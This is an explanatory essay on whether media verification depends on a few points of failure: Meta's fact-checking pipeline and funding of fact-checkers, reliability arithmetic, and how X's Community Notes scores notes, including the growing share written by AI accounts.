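# Concentration of verification capacity as a single point of failure

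## How a suspected fake gets checked, and what a single point of failure is

Media verification means finding out whether an image, recording or video shows what people say it shows, and telling the public the answer. Newsrooms do some of this work, as do fact-checkers (organisations that research public claims and publish verdicts) and social media platforms, which control what appears next to a post. Volunteers write corrections under other people's posts, and software companies sell detectors, programs that estimate whether a file is synthetic, meaning that someone generated or altered it with AI. The spread of synthetic media gives all of these groups more to do.

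A society's verification capacity is the number of suspect items that people and tools can together check in a given time, with the results seen by others, so a correct verdict that reaches nobody adds nothing to it.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops a whole system from working. Engineers look for one in any system that people depend on. Checking whether verification has one requires knowing its parts and how they connect.

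### One video, stage by stage

On 15 June 2025, two days into the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of smashed, smoking buildings under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page had 161,000 followers, and the post drew more than 700,000 views. The post's history is unusually well documented because one user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner. The Board put detailed questions to Meta and published the answers in its March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

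A person or a system first has to notice a fake. On Facebook, users can report a post, and Meta's software, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, uses signals such as those reports and comments that express disbelief. Fact-checkers also search for fakes themselves. This step went fairly well here. Six users reported the post nine times, and although Meta's systems did not send those reports to a human reviewer, a misinformation classifier added the post to the fact-checkers' queue on the day it went up.

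A fact-checker then has to choose the post. Outside the United States, Meta pays third-party organisations to fact-check posts, and their verdicts trigger labels on its platforms. Each organisation must hold a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or its European counterpart. The fact-checkers choose what to check from a queue that Meta fills. Selection comes early because gathering evidence and reaching a verdict take too many resources to do for everything, which is the premise of *ContextClaim* (2026), a paper on automating selection. Nobody picked the Haifa post, an ordinary outcome because Meta flags more potential misinformation than its partners can review. A referred post drops out of the queue after seven days if no one selects it. Meta defends this limit by pointing out that most views come in the first few days.

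Professional fact-checking has nine steps, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026): monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. Most people think of fact-checking as the adjudicating step. "Construct" means putting the claim into a form that evidence can settle. For pictures and video, gathering means finding out where the file came from, who made it, when, in what place, and why. Agence France-Presse (AFP), the news agency, did this work on a very similar video from TikTok and found it false and AI-generated.

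The fact-checker also publishes an article with its evidence and enters a rating in Meta's system, choosing from False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. AFP published its finding on the TikTok clip, so by this point there was a sound public verdict on what looked like the same footage.

The platform then handles matching. Meta's software looks for posts that are identical or nearly identical to the rated one and copies the rating to them. This is the only stage that multiplies capacity, since one verdict can cover thousands of reposts. It produced no match for the Haifa post. The Oversight Board suspected that added overlay text had put the post outside Meta's narrow matching rule. Yet Meta's definition of "near-identical" allows for small changes in overlay text, and *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta's page on the case, describes the video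 as apparently the same one that fact-checkers had already identified.

An earlier case shows that a small edit can keep the software from matching a copy to a known fake. In March 2025 a clip of a protest in Serbia, with chants of "Duterte" laid over it, circulated as a rally in the Netherlands for the arrested former president of the Philippines. Three Philippine fact-checkers rated versions of it false. According to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the software missed one copy, with around 100,000 views, because it also had a patriotic song on the soundtrack. The Board thought the copy should have counted as near-identical. It also accepted that looser matching could put a "false" label on posts that use the same footage to debunk the hoax. That risk is part of why Meta keeps the rule strict.

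Last, the platform has to show viewers the result. When a post is rated False, Meta puts a notice on it, warns people who are about to share it, and greatly reduces its distribution. Meta also has its own labels for manipulated media, but in this period it could apply them automatically only to still images. It could label a video only if the uploader disclosed AI use or Meta's in-house policy team stepped in, and nobody escalated the Haifa post to that team. The team learned of the post months later, through the appeal, and decided it was too late for a label to matter. The post disappeared because Meta, prompted by the panel, investigated the accounts behind the page and disabled three of them for breaking its rules on inauthentic behaviour and spam.

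Crowd notes, the corrections that users write and rate on X and now on Meta's platforms in the United States, follow the same steps with different people. Volunteers notice a post and one of them drafts a note. Others rate it, and the platform's software publishes it once enough people who usually disagree have found it helpful. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) points out that note-writers tend to rely on existing work by professional fact-checkers when a claim takes original research. The paper also notes that no shared database links fact-checks or notes to the content they concern, so a verdict that one platform acts on does not carry over to copies of the video on another. Copies of the Haifa clip appeared on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X.

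### Parts in series

Since a fake must get through every stage before a viewer sees a label, the stages run in series. If R₁ is the share of fakes that get through the first stage, R₂ the share of those that also get through the next, and so on, then the share that ends up with a label is the product:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The share of suspected fakes that pass every stage of checking can't exceed the share that passes the weakest stage. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six stages, and five of them each pass 95% of what reaches them, while fact-checkers choose only 20% of their queue. Then about 15% (0.95⁵ × 0.20) get through all six. Perfecting the other five stages would raise that only to 20%, so better software for noticing fakes would mostly lengthen the queue. Doubling the share that fact-checkers choose to 40% would raise it to 31%.

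In practice, a post that no fact-checker chooses can still get a label if the software matches it to a rated copy, or if Meta's policy staff act on their own. Neither route worked for the Haifa post. Every route on Facebook ends at a stage where Meta controls what viewers see, and no other organisation can do that job.

### Parts in parallel

Redundancy is the usual remedy: duplicate a critical part, so that the system survives the loss of one copy. Hillier (2021), a textbook author, uses a car with front and rear brakes, which stops if either set works. Parts arranged this way run in parallel. USACE's *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, states the rule that a parallel system fails only when all of its components fail, which gives:

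R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

Suppose three checkers look at every suspect video, and each misses 20% of the fakes. If their misses are independent, a fake gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Together they catch 99.2% of the fakes, compared with 80% for one checker alone.

If one verdict of "fake" is enough to trigger a label, adding checkers causes more genuine videos to be mislabelled. Three independent checkers who each wrongly judge 1% of genuine videos to be fake will together mislabel almost 3%. Requiring two or three of them to agree lowers that figure but lets more fakes through.

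The 0.8% figure depends entirely on independence, which is easy to lose. In a common-cause failure, several apparently separate parts fail together because they share a funder, tool, data source or rule. Nuclear safety engineers have worried about this for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells its analysts to look for groups of components with the same maker, mission, maintenance or environment, and to treat them as liable to fail from a single cause.

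Now let half of each checker's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps all three use the same detector, and a new video generator fools it. Then 10% of fakes get past everyone at once. Each checker also misses another 10% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. The total is about 10%, more than twelve times the independent figure. In general, if each of n checkers misses a share m of fakes, and a fraction β of those misses comes from the shared cause, the chance that all of them miss is roughly

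βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

Adding checkers shrinks only the right-hand term. With these numbers a fourth checker, or a fortieth, cannot bring the figure below 10%.

Three fact-checkers, Factly and Newschecker in India and VERA Files in the Philippines, each examined viral clips of supposed strikes in the war that produced the Haifa clip, and all three used the same commercial detector, Hive. A reader who saw the three sites agree might count that as three separate confirmations. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, argue that outputs which share a training source, an issuer or a weakness should be grouped together, and that agreement within a group should not count as several independent confirmations.

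But the three also had evidence besides Hive's results. Factly traced one clip to a TikTok account whose owner identified as a maker of AI videos. VERA Files pointed to visual flaws. Newschecker used a second detector and found that its video had been online since 27 May, more than two weeks before the war began, which settles the matter regardless of any detector's result. Full Fact, in Britain, consulted a forensics academic, Siwei Lyu, about a similar clip and looked into the account behind it. So β was well below one for these organisations on easy cases, where a careless creator had left a trail. They would depend much more on the software if a fake left no trail.

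### Two measures of concentration

Counting verifiers gives a poor idea of concentration when one of them does most of the work. The effective number of verifiers corrects for this. Take each verifier's share of the total output, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The score is the number of equal-sized verifiers that would be equally concentrated. Four organisations that each do a quarter of the work score four. Ten organisations score about 3.1 if one does 55% of the work and the other nine do 5% each.

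The formula does not account for whether organisations are independent of each other. Ten fact-checkers with equal output and the same funder score ten by output but one by funding, so it is useful to apply the formula to funders, tools and platforms as well as to the organisations themselves.

A removal test measures dependence more directly, by recomputing a system's output without its most active participants. If the largest verifier checked 550 of 1,000 labelled fakes, and other verifiers also checked 400 of those 550, removing it would lose 150 labels, whereas its share of the work would suggest 550. The test therefore accounts for duplication that shares alone don't show. Its weakness is that it assumes everyone else carries on as before. In practice, they might take over the lost work, or do worse than the test predicts if they had been building on the missing member's research.

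### What is in dispute

Arguments about concentration often run together three questions:

1. How many verifiers exist?
2. How independent are they of one another?
3. Through how many channels do their verdicts reach the public?

Augenstein and colleagues report 439 professional fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024, and dozens of companies sell detectors. These figures don't show whether the 439 projects share funders or software, or who sees their work. A correct verdict on the Haifa post was available from one of the world's largest news agencies, but people who viewed the post on Facebook saw no label.

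The channels that carry fact-checks to readers can also change while the number of verifiers stays the same. In September 2026 Meta began testing crowd notes in Latin America and suggested that it might stop working with professional fact-checkers, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. Its own Oversight Board asked it not to replace fact-checking with the notes, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The notes are currently far from a substitute. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts one fact-checking site had debunked. If Meta did make the switch, fact-checkers in the region could still publish on their own websites, but their labels would no longer appear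 in Meta's feeds.

The claim is that verification depends on a few shared funders, platforms, tools and rules, and that losing one of them would disable many verifiers at once. The main doubt is that hundreds of organisations and dozens of vendors provide plenty of redundancy, and recent history gives this objection some support. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, describes the profession's annual conference as full of money troubles and government obstacles, but also of people who thought their movement had survived.

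The strict definition of a single point of failure also supports the doubters, since it is hard to name one loss that would stop every verifier everywhere. But the answer depends on what one counts as the system. For somebody who gets nearly all their news from Facebook, the relevant system is Facebook's, and a single company runs its last stage.

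## Fact-checking organisations and their few funders

Meta decides what appears beside a post on Facebook and also pays many fact-checkers. A change in its budget can therefore weaken stages of fact-checking that it doesn't run, in dozens of countries at once. The damage would depend mostly on what other funding fact-checkers have.

### Accreditation and the choice of claims

The certificate that Meta's programme requires usually comes from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that trains journalists, set up in 2015. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) also issues one in Europe. According to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), signatories of its Code of Principles must disclose their methods, corrections policy, funding and ownership. They must also document each fact-check well enough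 for someone else to repeat it. The IFCN had roughly 180 signatories in February 2026.

The certificate gives readers some assurance that a fact-checker isn't a campaign group presenting itself as neutral. It also makes the two networks gatekeepers, since an organisation that lost its certificate would lose its place in Meta's programme and the income from it.

Accredited organisations choose which claims to check, within limits. AFP's 150 fact-checkers look for claims that are misleading, potentially dangerous and spreading widely, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025), an explainer by AFP. They do not check opinions. Meta sets narrower limits for work done under its programme, which targets viral hoaxes. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* rules out opinion and anything that politicians say. AI-made pictures and video usually fall under the "Altered"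 rating, but Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* excludes media that already carries one of the company's AI labels.

### How a verdict becomes a label and a payment

To get a post labelled, the fact-checker enters the post and the web address of its published article in an interface that Meta provides. Meta then links to the article from the post and notifies users who have already shared the post. If the author corrects the post, the rating comes off. Outside the United States, accounts that keep sharing posts rated False or Altered can also stop being recommended and lose the right to earn money from ads.

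The copies that Meta's matching software labels vastly outnumber the posts that fact-checkers rate themselves. Full Fact, the British charity, checked 2,596 cases for the programme in its first six years, a little over 400 a year, according to *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* (2025). Meta reported putting fact-checking labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025 alone, a figure quoted by Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Mündges coordinates the EFCSN and has an interest in the programme's survival, but the number comes from Meta's filings under an EU code on disinformation.

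Some evidence suggests that the labels reduce the spread of hoaxes, as Meta intends. One of the researchers in a study led from Sciences Po in Paris worked as a fact-checker at AFP for 18 months and collected data on 944 hoaxes, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Hoaxes that AFP fact-checked spread less afterwards than similar ones it had left unchecked, though part of the drop may have come from users' own behaviour rather than Meta's ranking. The comparison is imperfect because AFP skipped some claims for lack of evidence, and those may spread differently anyway.

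Meta pays for articles that fact-checkers link to specific posts on its platforms. It does not pay for checks of clips that circulate only on X. Nor does it pay for checks of politicians' own posts, though AFP regularly publishes them anyway. The amount Full Fact is entitled to also depends on how much checking it does under the programme.

This arrangement probably influences where fact-checkers look. In the IFCN survey, 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of the false content they dealt with, compared with 59.9% for X and 59.1% for TikTok. Meta's apps are so widely used that a high figure is expected, but a fact-checker with a small staff also has a financial reason to search them first.

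### How many fact-checkers there are

The Duke Reporters' Lab, at Duke University in the United States, has counted fact-checking projects since 2014. It counted 437 on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). In 2025 only 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped, the first time the lab had recorded three closures for every opening. The closures were spread fairly evenly across the continents. One of the best-known projects to close was the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which the paper abandoned after its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

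These totals change as the lab discovers projects it had missed. In June 2025 it put the figure for the end of 2024 at 451, and it has since raised its 2024 figure to 464. The latest count may also rise, which would make the fall look smaller.

A larger problem is that the census gives every project equal weight. AFP, with its 150 fact-checkers, and a website that two people run between other jobs each count as one project or a handful. The census is therefore good evidence of how many organisations exist but much weaker evidence of verification capacity.

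### Many organisations, one payer

The best source on funding is the IFCN survey. The network wrote to all its signatories between 3 and 15 February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries (77.5% of the membership) replied. Most of the funding questions received 137 answers.

Of those 137 organisations, 56.9% got at least half their 2025 income from a single source, and more than a third got at least three-quarters of it that way. Only 10.9% had no source that supplied more than 24%. In the survey, 67.2% called themselves vulnerable, defined as still operating but with a structural weakness such as a single funder or low reserves. Another 8.8% said they were in crisis, meaning, for example, that they had trouble meeting payroll or might close within six months. Of the 141, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, so an organisation that loses one contract can lose much of its newsroom.

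Meta's average share of fact-checking organisations' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and grants became the largest source, at 46.2%. Each organisation's answers had to total 100%, but the published averages for the eleven types of income add up to about 128%. The most likely explanation is that each average leaves out some organisations with no income of that type. If so, Meta's share of the whole field's revenue is lower than 34.3%, and the change from 2024 shows the direction of the trend more reliably than its size.

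Of the 85 organisations that answered a follow-up question about Meta, 18 drew more than three-quarters of their income from its fact-checking programme and another 14 drew between half and three-quarters. If Meta stopped paying, those 32 organisations would lose most of their income at about the same time.

The loss of a shared funder is a common-cause failure. Ten fact-checkers in a region can cover for one that loses its editor or goes bankrupt after a lawsuit, but not if the same company drops all ten and they are all laying people off. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, found that Meta's programme listed nearly 160 projects at the start of that year, about a third of all active fact-checking projects worldwide.

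Organisations vary widely in how much they depend on a few funders, and the effective number of funders measures the difference. Full Fact's *Funding* lists income of £3,054,478 for 2025, including £342,712 (11%) from Meta's fact-checking programme. Its effective number is about 17, counting Meta's two payments as one funder, Google's two as another, and each of the charity's thousands of individual donors separately. An organisation with 80% of its income from Meta and the rest from four equal grants would have an effective number of about 1.5. Like Full Fact, PolitiFact, the American fact-checker that Poynter owns, depended little on Meta, which supplied just over 5% of its revenue in 2024, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot*.

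Logically Facts was the fact-checking arm of Logically, a British company that had raised almost £30 million from investors. Meta and TikTok both had contracts with Logically and stopped working with it, for what earlier press reports called "commercial reasons". Logically went into administration, the British form of insolvency protection, in July 2025. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported that a firm run by one of Logically's early investors bought the technology and brand and kept more than 50 jobs. Logically Facts stopped publishing that year.

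Having two funders did not save the organisation, because both were social media platforms that bought much the same service and left at about the same time. The organisation's buyer kept the software, but the fact-checks ended, so verification capacity can disappear even when the rest of the business continues.

The February 2026 survey couldn't include organisations like this one that had closed during 2025, and their answers would have made the picture worse. It also lacks responses from roughly 40 signatories that still existed, and it doesn't cover fact-checkers outside the network. The answers are self-reported, and an organisation that hopes for grants has some reason to describe itself as vulnerable.

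### Meta's withdrawal so far

Facebook launched its fact-checking programme in December 2016, with PolitiFact among its first partners. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would end in the United States, saying that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", a charge they reject. Poynter (2025) reported that day that the decision ended contracts with ten American partners but left similar arrangements in about 119 countries in place. Meta began testing crowd notes in the United States in March 2025, and three weeks later it made the notes public and closed the American fact-checking programme.

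The American exit also had some effect abroad. Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country, according to Mündges, and notes written in the United States don't appear to users elsewhere. A false post from an American publisher can therefore reach readers in Europe or Asia without a correction.

Elsewhere the programme continued with less money. Meta cut its Indian partners' fees by a third to a half for six months, according to a report in *The Hindu* relayed by The Wire. In January 2026 Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, often for significantly less than before. The share of IFCN respondents in the programme fell from 61.4% in 2024 to 56.2% in 2025.

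Meta began testing crowd notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries on 9 September 2026. Users can sign up as contributors, but the public cannot see any notes during the test, and professional fact-checking continues. Meta gave no timeline for replacing the fact-checking programme there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Mündges points out that Meta also named no result that would lead it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of these countries.

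Fourteen organisations in the region belong to Meta's programme. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, asked the company the next day to use the notes only as a supplement, warning that the notes would also suffer if fact-checkers lost support.

Regulation may explain why Meta is moving faster in some places than others. Brazil, the company's largest market in the region, is not part of the test. Ivan Paganotti, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, told AFP that Brazilian regulation had forced platforms to build control and verification mechanisms, and that Meta might not make the same choice there (Reta, 2026, *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina*). In August 2026, under pressure from the EU, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check false claims about the Spanish border at Ceuta after a surge there left nearly 100 people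 dead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*).

By early December 2026, Meta had announced no date for a full rollout in Latin America. The end of the month is more pressing, because many of the renewed contracts expire then. Meta could leave without an announcement by letting them lapse, or it could again renew them for less money.

### Other shared supports

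Fact-checking organisations share some of their grant funders, so grants are a less safe alternative to Meta's money than the number of funders suggests. The IFCN gave support of some kind, including grants, legal help and travel money, to 53.3% of the organisations that answered its question on the subject. It therefore both certifies fact-checkers and supports many of them, and some of the money it gives out has come from technology companies. Full Fact's accounts, for example, list an earlier grant made jointly by the IFCN and YouTube.

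American foreign aid was another common source of funding. The end of USAID, the US government's aid agency, cut spending on media around the world, particularly in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the IFCN. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) gives the example of Dulamkhorloo Baatar, a Mongolian journalist who runs two organisations. Meta was the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, and USAID was a major supporter of the other organisation, a centre for journalism training and innovation. Both shrank, and Baatar took on work with companies and government bodies, including a project with the police on scams, to keep the fact-checkers going.

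Meta is a company and USAID a government agency, but Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, traces the problems with both funders to the United States, where political pressure pushed platforms to spend less on fact-checking and the aid programme ended abruptly. A fact-checker that drew half its income from each would have had an effective number of two funders, yet the same change of government put both at risk.

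Google funds fact-checking and for years also showed fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results, using ClaimReview, a tagging format that lets search engines and apps recognise a published fact-check and display its verdict. In June 2025 it announced that it would stop showing the verdicts in search, which removed one of the few routes to a large audience that didn't run through social media. At least one organisation has also received less money from Google. Full Fact's listed grants from Google and its charitable arm fell from about £849,000 in 2024 to about £360,000 in 2025, a bigger drop than any in its funding from Meta.

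### Whether survival means the field is robust

None of this has yet caused a collapse, and there is some evidence for optimism. As Jacobson points out, the total of 437 projects is only 27 below the record and higher than the 419 of 2020. It is also more than double the total at the end of 2016. In the IFCN survey, 62% of organisations said their audience had grown in 2025, and 45.3% called themselves highly adaptable. In Latin America, LatamChequea has 47 members, while only 14 organisations work with Meta.

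The United States, where Meta has already ended its fact-checking programme, is the closest thing to a test of how fact-checkers would cope without it. The number of American projects fell from 65 to 61 during 2025, and some of those losses had other causes, such as cuts at the *Washington Post*. Newsrooms in Connecticut, North Dakota and California also joined Gigafact, which publishes short yes-or-no fact-checks. If other countries responded similarly, the end of Meta's programme there would be little more than a setback.

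But the American partners were unusually well equipped to withstand the loss of Meta's money. They included AFP and *USA Today*, which have large businesses behind them, and PolitiFact, which got only 5% of its income from Meta. For the 32 organisations in the survey that rely on Meta for most of their income, the Mongolian case is probably a better guide to their prospects than the American one.

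A project can also survive in the count and do much less. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, promised in 2025 to go on fact-checking without Meta. By June 2026 it had updated its fact-check section only once since the previous October, although its editor said that it had published fact-checks under other headings and hoped to revive the section. The survey suggests that many others have cut back:

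| IFCN survey respondents who... | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| checked claims about elections and politics | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| checked claims about public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| checked claims about climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| worked with partners at least monthly | 35.3% | 58.4% |

The staffing rows are the strongest evidence against the optimists, since a field whose members cut jobs more often than they add them will probably check less. The share of organisations with ten or fewer full-time staff did fall from 73.7% to 61.7%, but growth is an unlikely explanation in a year of cuts. More likely, some of the smallest organisations closed, left the network or didn't answer.

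The evidence on coverage is weaker. Coverage of every topic in the survey declined, but the IFCN is unsure whether teams were doing less or had chosen to specialise, and the range of topics covered is a poor measure of the number of checks. A more direct measure, the number of articles with ClaimReview tags, fell 6%, from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to about 38,000 in the same months of 2025. Some decline was likely anyway, because 2024 was an exceptionally busy year for elections.

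More frequent collaboration could offset part of the loss by reducing how often different organisations check the same hoax. It could also make the organisations more alike if they come to rely on one another's research.

The optimists are right that the field has survived a bad year, but the damage was limited to the loss of ten American contracts and lower fees elsewhere. Meta was still paying fact-checkers in the rest of the world when the Duke lab counted 437 projects in June 2026.

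## Crowd notes and the few accounts that decide them

Crowd notes seem to avoid the fact-checkers' funding problem, because the volunteers who write and rate them are unpaid and no company can put them out of work by letting a contract lapse. But most contributors do very little, and by June 2026 a single piece of software was writing about half of the notes that X showed to its users, so losing one contributor could matter even in a very large crowd. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people had rated at least one note on X by December 2025, and Mündges quotes Meta's figure of more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States.

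### From a proposed note to a visible one

To join Community Notes on X, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. New members can only rate notes. X lets them write their own once they have built up a reliable record as raters.

A note is a short correction that a member writes under a post, usually with a link to a source. At first only other members can see it, under the status "Needs More Ratings". They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. The software rescores each note periodically, normally for two weeks. A note that scores well enough becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" and appears under the post for everyone. One that scores badly becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and even members must click to read it.

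In practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that now runs it. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, counted 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Fewer than 10% became visible, and about 79% were still waiting for a verdict. Some of these had too few ratings, while others had plenty of approval but nearly all of it from one political side.

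Meta built its version of Community Notes from X's published code, and contributors join and rate notes in much the same way. Unlike a fact-checker's False rating, a note doesn't reduce the post's distribution or give its author a strike. Meta said in September 2025 that it published about 6% of proposed notes, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026).

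### The agreement rule

If a simple majority decided which notes appeared, whichever side turned out in greater numbers could publish any note it liked. X also releases its code and ratings, so anyone trying to rig the vote would know exactly what to target. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the designers gave resistance to manipulation as one reason for not just adding up votes.

Instead, the software splits each rating into several parts. Wojcik and colleagues, the Twitter team behind the pilot, published the basic formula in 2022:

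r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ᵤₙ is the rating that the formula predicts user u will give note n, μ is the overall average rating, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater tends to be. The two f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval that the rater's generosity and leaning can't explain. This is the note's helpfulness score, and the main published version of the software shows a note to everyone when the score reaches about 0.40.

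Mathematicians call the method matrix factorisation because it breaks an enormous table of raters and notes down into a few numbers for each rater and each note. The software searches for the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones, without being given anyone's political leaning. On X, the resulting scale closely matches political leaning, with negative numbers for the left.

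Suppose that every left-leaning rater has an f of −1 and every right-leaning rater an f of +1, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for all of them. Two notes each get ten ratings:

- Five people from each side rate note A, and four on each side call it helpful.
- Eight people from the left and two from the right rate note B. All eight on the left call it helpful, and both on the right reject it.

Each note has 80% approval. Note A is equally popular on both sides, so its fₙ is zero and its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is enough. For note B, the formula has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

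0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 1
0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0

The solution is iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = −0.5, so note B stays hidden. Another hundred helpful ratings from the left wouldn't change that, because the note's leaning, fₙ, already accounts for them.

There is one more step, and it matters a good deal for concentration. The software applies a fixed penalty that pulls every score towards zero, and only a good supply of ratings can outweigh it, as Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain. In a simplified version, the score of a note like A is

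iₙ = n × d / (n + λ)

where n is the number of ratings, d is the average approval above the baseline (0.5 for note A) and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 2, a figure chosen only for illustration, five ratings give note A a score of 0.36 and ten give it 0.42. Nobody has changed their mind about the note, but it now passes. People who rate a lot can therefore decide the fate of many notes just by turning up.

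### Ten raters and 4,587 notes

Nudo and colleagues analysed the full public record of X's programme from January 2021 to December 2025, about 184 million ratings. The Gini coefficient was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means everyone rates equally often and a value close to 1 means one person does nearly all the rating. Roughly a fifth of the raters supplied four-fifths of the ratings. The yearly coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and has been 0.79 since, so the concentration looks settled.

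They then ran a removal test. Using X's published code, they deleted the ratings of the ten most active raters and scored all the notes again. Of 152,565 helpful notes, 4,587 lost that status, and 7,768 notes stopped being "Not Helpful". When they removed 10,000 raters, the set of "Not Helpful" notes had an overlap of only about 69% with the original set. Those 10,000 are about 0.8% of all raters. (The paper gives 0.007%, because it prints a fraction as if it were a percentage.)

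The most active raters are also the most partisan. Nudo and colleagues estimated each rater's leaning from the notes they approved under posts by Republican and Democratic accounts, a sample that covers about a tenth of all ratings. The most active tenth of raters split more sharply into two camps than the rest, and tilted towards the Republican side. Active raters also returned to the same authors far more often than chance predicts. The crowd behind a typical verdict is therefore less like the public than the headline figure of 1.3 million suggests, though this isn't necessarily bad for the agreement rule, which depends on having people who reliably disagree.

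Ten people affecting 3% of visible notes is a lot of influence, but the other 97% would not change. The test probably overstates what X would lose if the ten quit. The researchers had to unlock old notes to rescore them, whereas on X a note more than two weeks old would normally keep its status. They also assumed that nobody would rate more to fill the gap. The rating side of Community Notes holds up fairly well to losing its busiest people, though its sensitivity to a few raters leaves it open to capture by an organised group.

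### Who writes the notes

Note writing has changed much faster than note rating. According to Indicator, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes on X in 2024, and the top 7.5% wrote half. Between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month, so the top 1% was probably several hundred people. A few were not really individuals. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a security startup that automatically posted notes about cryptocurrency scams.

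In September 2025 X began admitting AI writers through an official interface. A developer registers an account, and the software tests its 50 most recent notes for working links, abusive language and how raters are likely to react. An account that passes gets a daily quota based on its record. It may publish 50 notes a day if its helpful notes exceed its unhelpful ones by 10% of its total notes, and the maximum of 500 if they do so by 20%. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process by June 2026, 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

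The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, in an early count, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the visible notes each day. Purnell, writing in June 2026 with data to March, expected AI to produce perhaps 10% to 20% of all notes by the middle of the year. That forecast was already out of date, since Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written half of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Miller and colleagues reported that their own AI writer, the Community Writer, wrote slightly more than half in June.

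| Period | Writers | Share of visible notes on X |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Top 1% of authors | Almost a third |
| Late 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| 2–29 June 2026 | The Community Writer | 52% |

The Community Writer works on posts that X users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, whether a post is true. A model trained on past notes first discards posts unlikely to get a visible note. Two versions of Grok then research the post on the web and on X, and each drafts up to three notes. Filters remove drafts that raters would probably dislike. For pictures and video, one filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, and a note that says a clip is out of context must link to an exact match.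 After publication, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to be rejected, sometimes after only three ratings.

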